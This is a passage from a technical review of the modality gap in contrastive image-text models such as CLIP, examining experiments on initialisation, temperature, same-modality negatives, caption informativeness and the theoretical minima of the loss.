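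If the gap came only from the starting weights, a model that started without a gap should not develop one during training. Liang and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of CLIP model from scratch on MSCOCO, with batches of 64 pairs and a temperature of 0.01. The first kind had ordinary random weights. For the second, they multiplied every text embedding by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and may mirror) the whole set without changing the distances within it. They chose the matrix that brought the texts as close as possible to their matching images, a method also used to align word embeddings from two languages.

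They trained each kind three times with different random seeds. The table gives the length of the gap vector with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Start | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.189 ± 0.002 | 1.299 ± 0.039 |
| Corrected | 0.039 ± 0.035 | 0.746 ± 0.063 |

The corrected models started with almost no gap and finished with a large one, so a model can end with a large gap without starting with one. But their final gap was 57 per cent as long as the ordinary models' gap. Both sets of models had the same data, batch size and temperature, so the starting point affected the size of the final gap, at least over this length of training. Liang and colleagues say that contrastive learning preserves the gap. That fits the ordinary runs, where the gap grew by 0.11, but in the corrected runs training created nearly all of it.

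The correction placed the two cones on top of each other, but they stayed narrow because a rotation can't spread the text embeddings out. The experiment shows that a gap can form even when the cones start together, but it doesn't show whether one would form if the embeddings started out spread over the sphere.

### Other starts without a gap

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, also started a CLIP model with a small gap and found a larger one after training. They write that the gap "cannot be simply closed before training". They recorded the first ten training steps from 100 random starts, using 2,048 MSCOCO pairs, and report that the gap grows in this early phase. They attribute the growth to mismatches, the many images in an untrained model that are closer to some other caption than to their own. In a run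 of 10,000 steps, the gap began to shrink steadily after about the hundredth step, but very slowly, so a measured gap depends partly on when training stopped.

Schrodi and colleagues removed the starting gap by replacing the text encoder with a second image encoder and giving both the same weights. They trained on 2,048 MSCOCO images, in batches of 64, for 1,200 passes through the data, using five random seeds. When both encoders received the same image, the length of the gap vector rose from 0 to 0.058, and the RMG stayed below 0.01. When they cropped and resized one of the two images half the time, the gap reached 0.265 and the RMG 0.149. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) and Mager and colleagues also found that two image encoders separated during training after starting together.

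When the gap starts at or near zero, the final gap thus ranges from 0.06 to 0.75 across experiments. Something other than the starting gap must account for this spread, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

Schrodi and colleagues conclude that the cone effect "can't be the main factor". Part of their evidence is their simulation in which the contrastive loss, applied directly to randomly scattered points, brought matching points almost together. Those points started spread over the whole sphere, so the simulation provides little evidence about narrow cones. They got stronger evidence by training models on synthetic pictures of digits with captions that listed every feature they had varied. These models started with a large gap and closed it. A starting gap is therefore neither necessary for a final gap nor enough to guarantee one.

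The starting weights can still affect the size of the gap, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that earlier work has recognised the dynamics of contrastive training as the root cause of the gap "regardless of the initialization". This is reasonable if it means only that a gap appears whatever the starting weights, but too strong if it also covers how large the gap becomes.

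### What small training runs leave uncertain

The 57 per cent figure comes from three pairs of training runs that were very small by CLIP's standards. With batches of 64, each matching caption is compared with 63 others, whereas CLIP's original training compared it with 32,767. A small batch is less likely to contain similar captions, so the loss can approach zero sooner and preserve more of the starting arrangement. If so, the starting weights would matter less with large batches. But harder comparisons could also push the modalities further apart, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. Liang and colleagues also set the temperature to 0.01, whereas CLIP's started at 0.07 and fell during training.

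Small datasets create a similar problem. A network can learn 2,048 images almost perfectly, after which the loss barely moves the embeddings. Their positions at that point may depend heavily on the starting weights. A model trained on 400 million varied pairs continues to get some of them wrong, so the loss keeps moving its embeddings.

Results from other training runs also suggest caution. Liang and colleagues trained four models from scratch on Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of web images with captions, to see whether the number of embedding dimensions affects the gap. It made little difference, and with 64 to 512 dimensions all four gaps were between 0.34 and 0.35. That is about a quarter of the gap in the ordinary MSCOCO models and less than half of the gap in the corrected ones. OpenAI's released CLIP has a gap of 0.82, between those of the Conceptual Captions models and the ordinary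 MSCOCO models. If its encoders started about 1.19 apart, as untrained models of this kind do, training shrank its gap by nearly a third, whereas training on MSCOCO widened the gap. To find out how much of CLIP's gap comes from the starting weights, researchers would need to train a model from a corrected start at a scale closer to CLIP's.

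## Experiments on temperature and the loss function

Liang and colleagues corrected models to start with almost no gap, but training opened one of 0.75. The starting weights can't explain that, so the next candidate is the training objective. Two of its features are easy to change, and changing either can shrink the gap almost to nothing. One is the temperature, which ends at 0.01 in CLIP. The other is the choice of negatives, the mismatched items that compete with the right answer, which in CLIP always come from the other modality. It is harder to tell whether the loss creates a large gap by itself or only when some pairs are impossible to match well.

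### Sliding the two sets together

Liang and colleagues began by moving a trained model's embeddings by hand. They embedded 5,000 MSCOCO pairs with CLIP, slid the images and texts towards each other along the gap vector, and scaled every embedding back to length 1:

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i-\lambda\vec g}{\|x_i-\lambda\vec g\|},\qquad y_i'=\frac{y_i+\lambda\vec g}{\|y_i+\lambda\vec g\|}.$$

The image and text embeddings were shifted toward each other by an amount set by λ. At λ = 0, neither set moves. Their averages meet at about λ = 0.5, and larger values move the sets past each other. Negative values widen the gap. The contrastive loss was recomputed after each shift, in batches of 50 image-text pairs.

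At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at CLIP's original gap of 0.82, and closing the gap raised it. The loss fell to a second minimum after the text embeddings had moved past the image embeddings. At higher temperatures, the peak between the two minima faded, and closing the gap lowered the loss. Liang and colleagues took the peak as evidence of a repulsion that keeps the modalities apart when the temperature is low.

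"Mind the Gap" calls a gap of 0.82 the global minimum of the loss, but the experiment shows only that it is the minimum along the one line tested. Each of the 10,000 embeddings can move in 511 independent directions on the sphere, so the full arrangement has more than five million degrees of freedom, and the experiment varies only one. Training had also already adjusted the embeddings to lower this loss at this temperature, so almost any large move from where training stopped could raise it. The loss would be lower if the two embeddings in every pair coincided and the pairs were spread over the sphere, but the experiment doesn't test that arrangement.

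It also helps to work out what the shift does to the similarities. Before the embeddings are scaled back to length 1, the similarity of image i and text j becomes

$$x_i\cdot y_j+\lambda\,\vec g\cdot x_i-\lambda\,\vec g\cdot y_j-\lambda^2\|\vec g\|^2.$$

When a photo is matched against captions, the second and fourth terms are the same for every caption and cancel in the softmax. The third would cancel too if the gap were exactly at right angles to the variation among the texts. Closing an ideal gap of this kind would change no ranking in either direction. The only effect would come from scaling, because the shifted embeddings are shorter than 1 and lengthening them to 1 stretches the differences between similarities. Given the average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured, 0.47 between images and 0.51 between texts, closing the gap would stretch these differences by about 20 per cent,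 which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0083.

This scaling is enough to explain the result at high temperatures, where the loss depends mainly on how much the average similarity of matched pairs exceeds that of mismatched pairs. The shift doesn't change this difference, but the scaling increases it, most of all near the point where the average image and text embeddings meet. Closing the gap would therefore lower the loss at high temperatures whether or not anything repels the two sets of embeddings at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss may rise because the shift disturbs some rankings or because larger differences in similarity increase the loss from existing mistakes. Neither explanation implies that a model trained to have a small gap would have a higher loss.

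### Retraining at other temperatures

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is a better test because every embedding can move. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO in batches of 64 at six fixed temperatures: 1/100, 1/50, 1/30, 1/20, 1/10 and 1. The final gap was smaller at higher temperatures. It shrank greatly or closed at 1/10 and 1, but it remained at low temperatures. Mager and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.02 by raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.7 while fine-tuning CLIP on the same dataset.

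This fits the invented batch of three pairs. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was almost zero even though the image and text embeddings in each pair were still far apart. At a temperature of 1, the loss could fall much further only if the paired embeddings moved close together, which a wide gap prevents.

All these models started with CLIP's gap. Training at high temperature can remove this gap, so the starting position doesn't make it permanent. The gap persists at low temperature, but those runs can't show what created it.

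### Six pairs on a sphere

Liang and colleagues suspected that the barrier at low temperature came from pairs that the model gets wrong, such as photos with almost interchangeable captions. They built a small simulation on a three-dimensional sphere. They placed six images on the equator, 15 degrees apart, and started the captions above them. Two captions were mismatched, so that each of their images was closer to the other's caption than to its own. They then moved all the captions down towards the equator while keeping the images fixed.

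In the simulation, the barrier again appeared at low temperature and disappeared at higher temperatures. When the researchers removed the mismatched pairs, the barrier disappeared at low temperature too. They concluded that low temperature and mismatched pairs, whether from labelling errors or hard examples, both help form the gap.

The geometry explains the result. If a caption is at an angle θ from the pole and its longitude differs from an image's by Δφ, their similarity is

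$$\sin\theta\,\cos\Delta\varphi.$$

Moving the captions down towards the equator increases sin θ for all of them, so every similarity grows by the same factor. This sharpens the probabilities, just as lowering the temperature does. When every image's own caption is the most similar, sharper probabilities always help, and the loss keeps falling until the captions reach the equator. When two neighbouring captions are swapped, sharper probabilities also raise the penalty for the mistakes. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this swapped layout is lowest with the captions 68 degrees above the equator, where it is 0.81, compared with 1.19 on the equator. At temperatures above about 0.027, the loss is lowest with the captions on the equator.

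The captions stay away from the images in this simulation because distance lowers the model's confidence, and high confidence increases the loss when some answers are wrong. The simulation has no other way to lower confidence. CLIP could also do so by raising its temperature, which it trains along with its weights. Instead, its temperature fell to the lowest value allowed, which suggests that sharper probabilities would still have reduced the loss on the training data. This is evidence that unavoidable mistakes are not why CLIP's gap persists at the end of training, at least by this route. They may matter more near the beginning, when the model gets most pairs wrong.

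### Two image encoders and identical pictures

If a gap requires mismatched pairs, a model that has learned to match every pair correctly shouldn't have one. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe tested this in *It's Not a Modality Gap* by removing several proposed causes at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder that had its own random weights, and applied a fixed transformation to its embeddings so that the two sets overlapped at the start. Each matching pair was the same image twice. They trained on 2,048 MSCOCO images in 512 dimensions, with batches of 64, for 1,200 passes through the data.

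| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two averages | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 50% | 100% |
| Contrastive loss | 4.83 | 0.00 |

The classifier was trained on 80 per cent of the embeddings and correctly classified all of the remaining 20 per cent, so the 512 dimensions alone don't explain its accuracy. Fahim and colleagues concluded that a contrastive loss with two encoders creates the gap even with only one modality, and proposed calling it the contrastive gap.

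The two sets of embeddings are completely separated, but the distance between them is only 0.06, about 7 per cent of CLIP's 0.82. Sets this close can still be perfectly separable if the embeddings hardly vary along the direction that separates them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the loss can move two encoders' embeddings apart, but it gives little reason to think that this effect alone produces a gap as wide as CLIP's.

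The encoders also make mistakes early in training even when both receive identical pictures. The loss began at 4.83, higher than the 4.16 that results from giving all 64 choices equal probability, so many images must at first have been closer to the wrong partner. Yaras and colleagues attribute the growth of the gap in the first training steps to such temporary mismatches. Once the encoders match every image correctly, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to bring the two sets of embeddings back together. This would reconcile the result with the six-pair simulation, where the barrier disappears when every match is correct.

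Fahim and colleagues put more weight on the number of dimensions. When they trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 MSCOCO pairs, the images and texts began in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged into rings and finally filled the sphere together. They then fine-tuned the released CLIP with new final layers of 32, 64 or 128 dimensions, at a temperature of 0.01. For comparison, they added two terms to the loss, one that rewards uniformity within each modality and one that rewards alignment. The table gives averages over three random seeds:

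| Dimensions | Gap, standard loss | Classifier accuracy | Gap, added terms | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.10 | 78% | 0.07 | 59% |
| 64 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.07 | 65% |
| 128 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.08 | 73% |

With the standard loss, the gap grew more than sixfold from 32 to 128 dimensions. This conflicts with the results of Liang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions 3M and found that the gap stayed near 0.35 from 64 to 512 dimensions. The fine-tuning runs lasted only nine epochs at a low learning rate, so some of the difference between dimensions may come from how quickly the new layers learned.

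Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to low uniformity, because the embeddings use only a small part of the space. Adding uniformity and alignment terms to the loss doesn't establish this, since the alignment term directly penalises the distance between matching images and texts and would shrink the gap whatever its cause. Testing their explanation would require adding the uniformity term alone.

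### Handwritten digits at fourteen temperatures

The idealised experiment produced a tiny gap, but Mager and colleagues obtained a large one from two image encoders trained on handwritten digits. Both encoders had the same architecture, a small transformer with 116,000 parameters and 48-dimensional embeddings. They started with the same weights, so they initially produced identical embeddings for identical inputs, and then trained separately.

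They made each pair by altering one picture twice, with independent random changes: a rotation of up to 45 degrees in either direction, a crop, changes in brightness and contrast, and added noise. Each encoder received one version. They trained models at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1, in batches of 2,048 pairs, for 250 passes through the data.

At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately and ended 0.75 apart. A linear classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 100 per cent accuracy. As the temperature rose to 0.09, the distance fell steadily to 0.07, and stayed near that level at all higher temperatures. The classifier's accuracy dropped steeply at a temperature of about 0.09, to roughly the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

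Temperature also changed the cosine similarities. At the lowest temperature, 0.01, the cosines fell within a narrow range, well below 1 for matching pictures and well above 0 for mismatched ones. At a temperature of 1, they were close to 1 for matching pictures and ranged from −1 to 1 for mismatched ones, with an average near 0. A second linear classifier could identify the digit from its embedding 92.2 per cent of the time at 0.01 and 97.2 per cent at 1. The encoders had evidently learned to recognise digits at both temperatures, but they gave the same digit similar embeddings only at high temperatures.

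Mager and colleagues had predicted that the gap comes from using this loss with two independent encoders, and not from the temperature. The results on digits support only the first half of that prediction. With everything else fixed, changing the temperature shrank the gap from nearly as wide as CLIP's to almost nothing. Their abstract therefore describes the gap as a failure of the loss "only at low temperatures".

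### Negatives from the same modality

The other feature to change is the set of negatives. The standard loss stays the same if all the image embeddings move away from all the text embeddings, as long as the differences between similarities don't change. Mager and colleagues proposed a version called xNCE (mixed noise-contrastive estimation), in which such a move increases the loss.

A batch has one list of image embeddings and one list of text embeddings. Before calculating the similarity table, xNCE swaps the two embeddings in a chosen fraction r of the pairs, putting the text embedding in the image list and the image embedding in the text list. It then computes the table and the loss as usual.

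Suppose xNCE swaps the dog pair in the invented batch of a dog, a bicycle and a harbour. The first list now contains "a brown dog", the bicycle photo and the harbour photo, and the second contains the dog photo, "a red bicycle" and "boats in a harbour". The diagonal still holds the three matching pairs, but the bicycle photo now has the dog photo as one of its negatives, and "a brown dog" has the other two captions as its negatives. In a large batch, about 2r(1 − r) of the negatives come from the same modality, or half when r is 0.5 and 2 per cent when r is 0.01.

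A modality gap like CLIP's leads to a large penalty under this loss. Two CLIP image embeddings have an average cosine of 0.47, while an image and its caption rarely exceed 0.4. If a photo has a cosine of 0.30 with its caption and 0.47 with another photo among its negatives, that one negative produces a penalty of about 17 at a temperature of 0.01. Guessing at random in a batch of 32,768 gives a loss of only 10.4. Moving the modalities farther apart would increase the penalty, because the photo would become less similar to its caption but stay as similar to the other photo. To reach a low loss, an image has to be closer to its own caption than to other images, which is possible only if the image and text embeddings come together.

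Swapping half the pairs in the digit experiment reduced the distance at a temperature of 0.01 from 0.75 to 0.09. The distance was 0.13 at a temperature of 0.03 and less than 0.05 at temperatures of 0.05 and above. A little separation remained at the lowest temperatures, where the linear classifier could still identify the encoder in most cases. Digit-reading accuracy at a temperature of 0.01 also fell, from 92.2 to 88.1 per cent. On MSCOCO, fine-tuning CLIP with only 1 per cent of the pairs swapped gave a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the standard loss.

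Researchers who build search engines had already seen this problem with text alone. *Exploring Dual Encoder Architectures for Question Answering* (2022) trained one encoder for questions and another for answers. In plots, the question and answer embeddings formed two disjoint groups unless the encoders shared their final projection layer. In *SamToNe*, Moiseev, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2023) found that even with this layer shared, the groups touched but remained separable on two collections of questions and answers.

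Their remedy was to add other questions to the negatives for each question. With $q_i$ for a question and $p_i$ for its answer, the loss for one question is

$$-\log\frac{e^{q_i\cdot p_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot p_j/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{q_i\cdot q_j/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.01, this made the questions and answers overlap in t-SNE plots. Those plots are weak evidence, since t-SNE has much the same limitations as UMAP. But Moiseev and colleagues also measured the ratio of the similarity between two random questions to the similarity between a question and a random answer. Under their loss, this ratio centred on 1, as it should if questions and answers occupy the same region. An older method called PAIR, which penalises similarity within one group through a separate loss, did not have this effect. Including both kinds of negative in the same fraction, where they are weighed directly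 against the right answer, seems to matter.

Negatives from the same modality have a drawback when a dataset contains many duplicates, because the loss also pushes copies of the same item apart. Moiseev and colleagues found that adding negatives on both sides made retrieval slightly worse on one of the question collections, where only 17 per cent of the documents were unique. Image captions could cause a similar problem, since one such as "a man riding a wave" can describe many different images.

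*Mitigate the Gap* (2024) applied the idea to CLIP by adding a loss that contrasts images with other images. Its experiments indicate that adding the same kind of loss for texts is unnecessary. *TeMo* (Duka, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) changes both the temperature and the loss function. It gives each pair its own temperature, higher for more similar pairs, and gradually replaces the standard loss with one that also compares images with images and texts with texts.

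### Whether the digits rule out mismatched pairs

xNCE shows that a different loss can prevent the gap. The digit experiment was meant to show something stronger, that the standard loss creates the gap whatever the data are like. But although both encoders receive handwritten digits, they don't receive the same picture. If one version is turned 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, the two differ by a quarter turn, and neither encoder has any information about what happened to the other's input.

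A batch of 2,048 also contains about 200 pictures of each digit. After rotation, cropping and noise, some of those will look more like a given picture than its true partner does, and the encoders can't learn to avoid every resulting mismatch. The experiment removes the difference between modalities and the separate starting cones, but it keeps the mismatched pairs that produced the barrier in the six-pair simulation. Mager and colleagues assume errors that training can't eliminate when they explain why the loss fails at low temperature.

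The gap was only 0.06 with identical pictures in the idealised experiment, but 0.75 with the altered digits. This difference would be expected if imperfect pairs widen the gap, but the two experiments also used different images, batch sizes and numbers of dimensions, so the comparison can't show whether imperfect pairs were the cause.

Imperfect pairs could also change which arrangement of embeddings is best. With perfect pairs, the best arrangement has no gap, but Schrodi and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which limiting how closely partners can align produces a best arrangement with a gap. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports numerical simulations in which the two sets stay apart, and the distance between them grows as the modalities become less compatible.

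Imperfect pairs can't fully explain the gap either, because the digits were just as hard to match at a temperature of 0.1, where the gap was small, and under xNCE, which nearly closed the gap even at 0.01. The large gap required a low temperature and negatives taken only from the other encoder. Another set of runs, with both encoders given the same altered picture at each of the 14 temperatures, could show whether it also required the pictures to differ. If the gap at 0.01 stayed near 0.75, the loss would be enough to produce it. If the gap fell to about 0.06, that would mean most of it comes from differences between the two pictures.

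## Experiments on how much the captions say

The altered digits in Mager and colleagues' experiment were imperfect matches, and ordinary captions match their images even less closely. A photograph of a dog on a beach also shows the weather, the dog's collar and the people behind it, and the caption may mention any of these or none. Schrodi and colleagues call this mismatch information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the modality gap. In their experiments, the gap was smaller when captions were more detailed. They only partly explain how details missing from captions separate the image and text embeddings.

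### From missing words to separate regions

The image encoder has to output one embedding for the dog photo without access to the caption. If the caption is "a brown dog", the best embedding is close to the embedding of those words, and if it is "a day at the beach", the best embedding is somewhere else. The encoder can only output an embedding that partly fits each possible caption, so the average similarity between images and their captions stays below 1. The text encoder's task is easier because most of what a caption mentions is in the image, but the caption doesn't specify what else the image shows.

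Leaving details out of captions limits alignment only if the omissions are unpredictable. If captions never mentioned the weather, for example, the image encoder could ignore it and still match every caption perfectly.

The contrastive loss falls when matching pairs become more similar or mismatched pairs become less similar. Once matching pairs are as similar as they can get, only the second change can reduce it further. In CLIP every mismatched pair consists of an image and a text, so Schrodi and colleagues conclude that training pushes image and text embeddings apart. They suspect that this happens through a few coordinates, such as those that separate the modalities in released models, because these can make mismatched pairs much less similar while barely reducing the similarity of matching ones.

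This last step doesn't follow, because a coordinate with one value for all images and another for all texts adds the same amount to every image–text similarity, which leaves the loss unchanged. Limited alignment can explain why training stops pulling matching images and texts together, but not why the two sets separate.

### When a gap costs nothing

Schrodi and colleagues also tried to show that the best possible arrangement can have a gap. They placed two images and two captions on a circle and paired each image twice with its own caption and once with the other image's caption. They searched all positions in steps of 6 degrees. The loss was lowest with the images at 0 and 42 degrees and their captions at 276 and 126 degrees, so each caption was 84 degrees from its own image.

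In this example the loss depends only on how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to the other one. The image's own caption is the right answer two times out of three, so the loss is lowest when the softmax gives it a probability of 2/3. This requires

$$s_{\text{own}}-s_{\text{other}}=\tau\ln 2.$$

At a temperature of 1, the required difference is 0.693, and the search found an arrangement with a gap and a difference of 0.692. But placing each caption exactly on its image, with the two pairs 72 degrees apart, gives 0.691. The search selected the arrangement with the gap only because it moved in 6-degree steps. On a finer grid, arrangements with and without a gap reach the same minimum loss. The example therefore shows that a gap need not raise the loss when matches are uncertain. If every match were certain, the lowest loss would require the largest possible difference,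 which is reached only when each caption lies exactly on its image and the two pairs are at opposite poles.

Chowers and colleagues use an even smaller example to argue that information imbalance does not cause the gap. Two images share one caption, and they derive that the loss is lowest only when all three points coincide. If the images are at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the caption, the part of the loss that depends on their positions is proportional to

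$$d_1+d_2+2\log\left(e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}\right).$$

When the two distances are equal, the loss is 2 log 2, whatever their size. The derivative in their proof omits one of the two identical logarithms, which makes the images seem to be drawn towards the caption. With both logarithms included, their example agrees with the one on the circle. The loss neither opens nor closes a gap, so the starting weights and the course of training would determine where the points end up.

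### Digits with five attributes

To test their explanation, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset of images whose contents they could list, called Multi-modal Attributes and Digits (MAD). They made the images from handwritten digits, varying five attributes: stroke thickness, swelling, fractures in the strokes, size and colour. A full caption named the digit and all five attributes in random order. For the other captions, they removed attributes but left the images unchanged.

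They trained small CLIP models in batches of 128 for 200 passes through the data. The number of attributes in a caption strongly affects how ambiguous the matching task is. The last column below is a calculation that assumes all attribute values are equally common and the omitted attributes are chosen at random:

| Attributes named | Example caption | Other images in the batch that fit |
|---|---|---|
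| 5 | swelling-thickening-6-red-small-fracture | 0.08 |
| 4 | swelling-thickening-6-red-small | 0.24 |
| 3 | swelling-thickening-6-red | 0.7 |
| 2 | swelling-thickening-6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | swelling-6 | 5.0 |

The gap shrank and accuracy rose as the captions named more attributes. These trends held across several embedding sizes. With full captions, the gap started large and closed during training. In UMAP plots, the images and texts began as separate clusters and ended up mixed. Such plots are better evidence that a gap has closed than of how wide it is, since the points mix only if many images have texts among their nearest neighbours.

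Schrodi and colleagues describe the full captions as containing all the information, but the captions don't describe the handwriting, so two large red sixes with different shapes can have the same caption. A caption's word order also can't be recovered from its image. The encoders can ignore both handwriting and word order because a full caption almost always fits only one image in the batch. This suggests that the gap depends less on how much a caption omits than on whether its words identify the image.

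### Cutting captions in half

For a test on real data, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about 9.3 million pairs from CC12M, a collection of web images that Char and colleagues also used. One model received the complete captions. The second received the first or second half of each caption, chosen at random, and the third received a random quarter, always of consecutive words. In their talk on the paper, they give the example "A red cat on a tree with yellow leaves", which becomes "cat on" in the quarter version. All three models trained for 30 passes over the data in batches of 1,760, with all other settings the same.

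Fuller captions again produced smaller gaps and better retrieval. This is the best evidence that the result extends beyond artificial digits. It also partly addresses the criticism in *Decipher the Modality Gap* that most explanations of the gap rest on numerical examples with few pairs.

The size of the effect on the regions themselves is harder to judge, because for these runs Schrodi and colleagues report the RMG and the average distance between matching pairs, and both can rise because of poor alignment alone. During training, the RMG dropped at about the 25th pass, while matching pairs kept moving apart. Cutting captions also changes more than their information, since a fragment such as "cat on" is shorter and less grammatical than a normal caption.

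Removing poor pairs from a dataset is another way to reduce information imbalance. Schrodi and colleagues compared models trained on CommonPool before and after filtering. The table shows the length of the gap vector on MSCOCO for three of the five filters:

| Pool size | No filter | Image-based | LAION-2B-based | CLIP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.733 | 0.356 | 0.346 | 0.519 |
| Medium | 0.773 | 0.677 | 0.482 | 0.639 |
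| Large | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.742 | 0.800 |
| Extra large | 0.875 | not reported | 0.849 | 0.862 |

Every filter narrowed the gap at every size tested. But filtering also leaves fewer pairs to train on, and smaller pools had narrower gaps even without filtering. The image-based filter halved the gap in the small pool, although choosing pairs by their images is not an obvious way to find complete captions. The effect nearly disappeared in the extra-large pool, where filtering shortened the gap vector by at most 3 per cent, though it reduced the RMG more, from 0.586 to 0.531 with the LAION-2B-based filter. Filtering seems to have improved the matching of pairs in the largest models without bringing the two regions much closer together.

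### The gap as a way to express uncertainty

The models trained on full and half captions finished with very similar validation losses, but the full-caption model was clearly better at retrieval. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the losses were similar because the models' predictions differed in entropy, which measures how widely the softmax spreads its probability over the possible answers. Entropy is close to zero when one caption gets nearly all the probability, and highest when all captions get equal shares. Incomplete captions favour predictions with higher entropy because, if a caption fits six images equally well, a model that puts 99 per cent on one of them will usually be wrong and incur a large loss.

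Training can raise the entropy by raising the temperature, which makes all predictions less confident at once, or by moving the embeddings, which can make individual predictions less confident. In the invented batch at a temperature of 0.01, the dog photo's own caption has a probability of 0.993. If the similarity between the photo and that caption fell from 0.30 to 0.26 and the other similarities stayed the same, the probability would fall to 0.73. The photo and its caption would also be farther apart, so the RMG would rise.

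Schrodi and colleagues tested whether the gap and the temperature can substitute for each other by taking the model trained on full captions and fine-tuning it on quarter captions twice, once with a learnable temperature and once with the temperature frozen at its earlier learned value, about 0.0125. They predicted that both models would reach a similar entropy, but that the frozen model would have a larger gap because it could adjust only its embeddings. The results matched both predictions.

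They interpret the gap as a feature that gives the model more control over its uncertainty, but they note in a footnote that they do not claim a causal relationship between the gap and entropy. The changes that raise the entropy may simply affect the measured gap as well. The experiment does support the narrower causal claim that freezing the temperature makes the gap grow more when captions get worse.

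The distinction matters because widening the gap doesn't always raise the entropy. Shifting all image embeddings by the same vector affects the entropy mainly when the embeddings are scaled back to length 1. The larger the part they share, the less length remains for what distinguishes them, so differences in similarity shrink and the predictions become less confident. This would supply the step missing from the original argument by explaining why training would separate the modalities when many matches are uncertain.

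The idea that the gap makes all predictions less confident fits OpenAI's CLIP less well, because training lowered that model's temperature to its limit, which has the opposite effect. The gap might still help with particular images that are hard to match, through the part of the distance that varies from pair to pair, since an offset shared by every image can't single those images out.

### What captions usually mention

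Schrodi and colleagues attribute object bias, the tendency of embeddings to depend more on objects than on attributes, to what captions usually mention. People nearly always name the main object in a picture but mention its colour, size or condition less consistently. If an image encoder can't predict which details a caption will contain, it can match images to captions most reliably by giving most weight to the details that captions usually include.

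They measure it with the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

$$\mathrm{MOAD}=\tfrac12\,\overline{\left(s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\right)}-\tfrac12\,\overline{\left(s^{+}_{\text{att}}-s^{-}_{\text{att}}\right)}.$$

Here $s^{+}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average similarity of two images that show the same object, and $s^{-}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average for two images that show different objects. The other two terms are the same averages for attributes, and the bars denote averages over all objects or attributes. A positive value means that sharing an object makes two images more alike than sharing an attribute does.

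Most of the 98 released models had a positive object bias, and the bias was lower among models trained on more data. A lower object bias was not associated with better recognition of attributes. Models that were good at recognising objects also tended to be good at recognising attributes.

Word frequency doesn't explain the bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset. The bias seems to depend on how likely a caption is to name a feature when the image shows it. Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on MAD. Each model's captions always named one particular feature, different for each model, plus one other feature chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the feature that its captions always named, such as colour or thickness. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, as expected, since the text encoder's input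 shows which features the caption names.

In another experiment, every caption named the digit, but attributes appeared only often enough to make all words equally common. MOAD was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the embedding size. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 when every caption also named every attribute. Captions therefore account for much of the bias in these models, but some remains even when they name digits and attributes equally often. Such a bias matters when describing an image embedding in words, because it would make "bicycle" count for more than "red" for a photo of a red bicycle.

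### Imbalance or any imperfect match

Gaps also arise between two encoders that both receive images. Mager and colleagues cite such experiments as evidence that neither differences between kinds of data nor the starting weights cause the gap. In their own experiment with altered images of digits, the embeddings of the two versions also separated at low temperature, although neither version contained more information than the other.

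The objection to the word "imbalance" is a good one, but most of the argument still holds. Alignment is limited whenever one encoder can't predict what the other has received, as when a caption omits the weather or two pictures are rotated by different amounts. In their talk, Schrodi and colleagues describe the problem more broadly, as each member of a pair having some information that the other lacks. "Imperfect match" would cover all these cases, and "information imbalance" would refer to the one-sided form that is common in captioned photographs.

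Schrodi and colleagues trained two image encoders on paired images, which helps separate this effect from the loss itself. Cropping half of the second images during training raised the final gap from 0.058 to 0.265, even though they tested the models trained with and without cropping on identical, uncropped images and both matched every image correctly. The larger gap therefore can't come from differences between the test images. Training on imperfect pairs led the two encoders to place the same picture in different positions.

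The smaller gap of 0.058 still needs another explanation, since identical images match perfectly. The larger gap of 0.265 is only about a third of CLIP's 0.82. Captions omit more than a random crop does, so they could plausibly produce a wider gap. However, no experiment here measures how much of CLIP's gap would disappear if its 400 million captions were complete.

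## Mathematical analyses of why the gap forms

If the encoders could place every embedding anywhere on the sphere, the contrastive loss at a fixed temperature would be lowest when each image embedding coincided with its caption's and the pairs were spread evenly over the sphere, leaving no gap. There are five mathematical analyses of why trained models nevertheless have one. In some, changing an assumption, such as the fixed temperature, moves the minimum of the loss or makes it no longer unique. Others examine why training stops before reaching the minimum. Some of the disagreement about the gap's cause comes from confusing these two kinds of result.

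### The minimum at a fixed temperature

Wang and Isola's theorem about alignment and uniformity covers a single encoder. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, by Yi, Douady and Chen, extends it to two. As the number of pairs N grows, the loss (summed over both directions of matching) minus 2 log N tends to

$$-\frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y]+\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y'}e^{x\cdot y'/\tau}+\mathbb{E}_y\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}e^{x'\cdot y/\tau},$$

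where x and y are a matching pair and x′ and y′ are random items. Yi and colleagues prove that the sum is lowest only when every pair coincides and both modalities spread uniformly.

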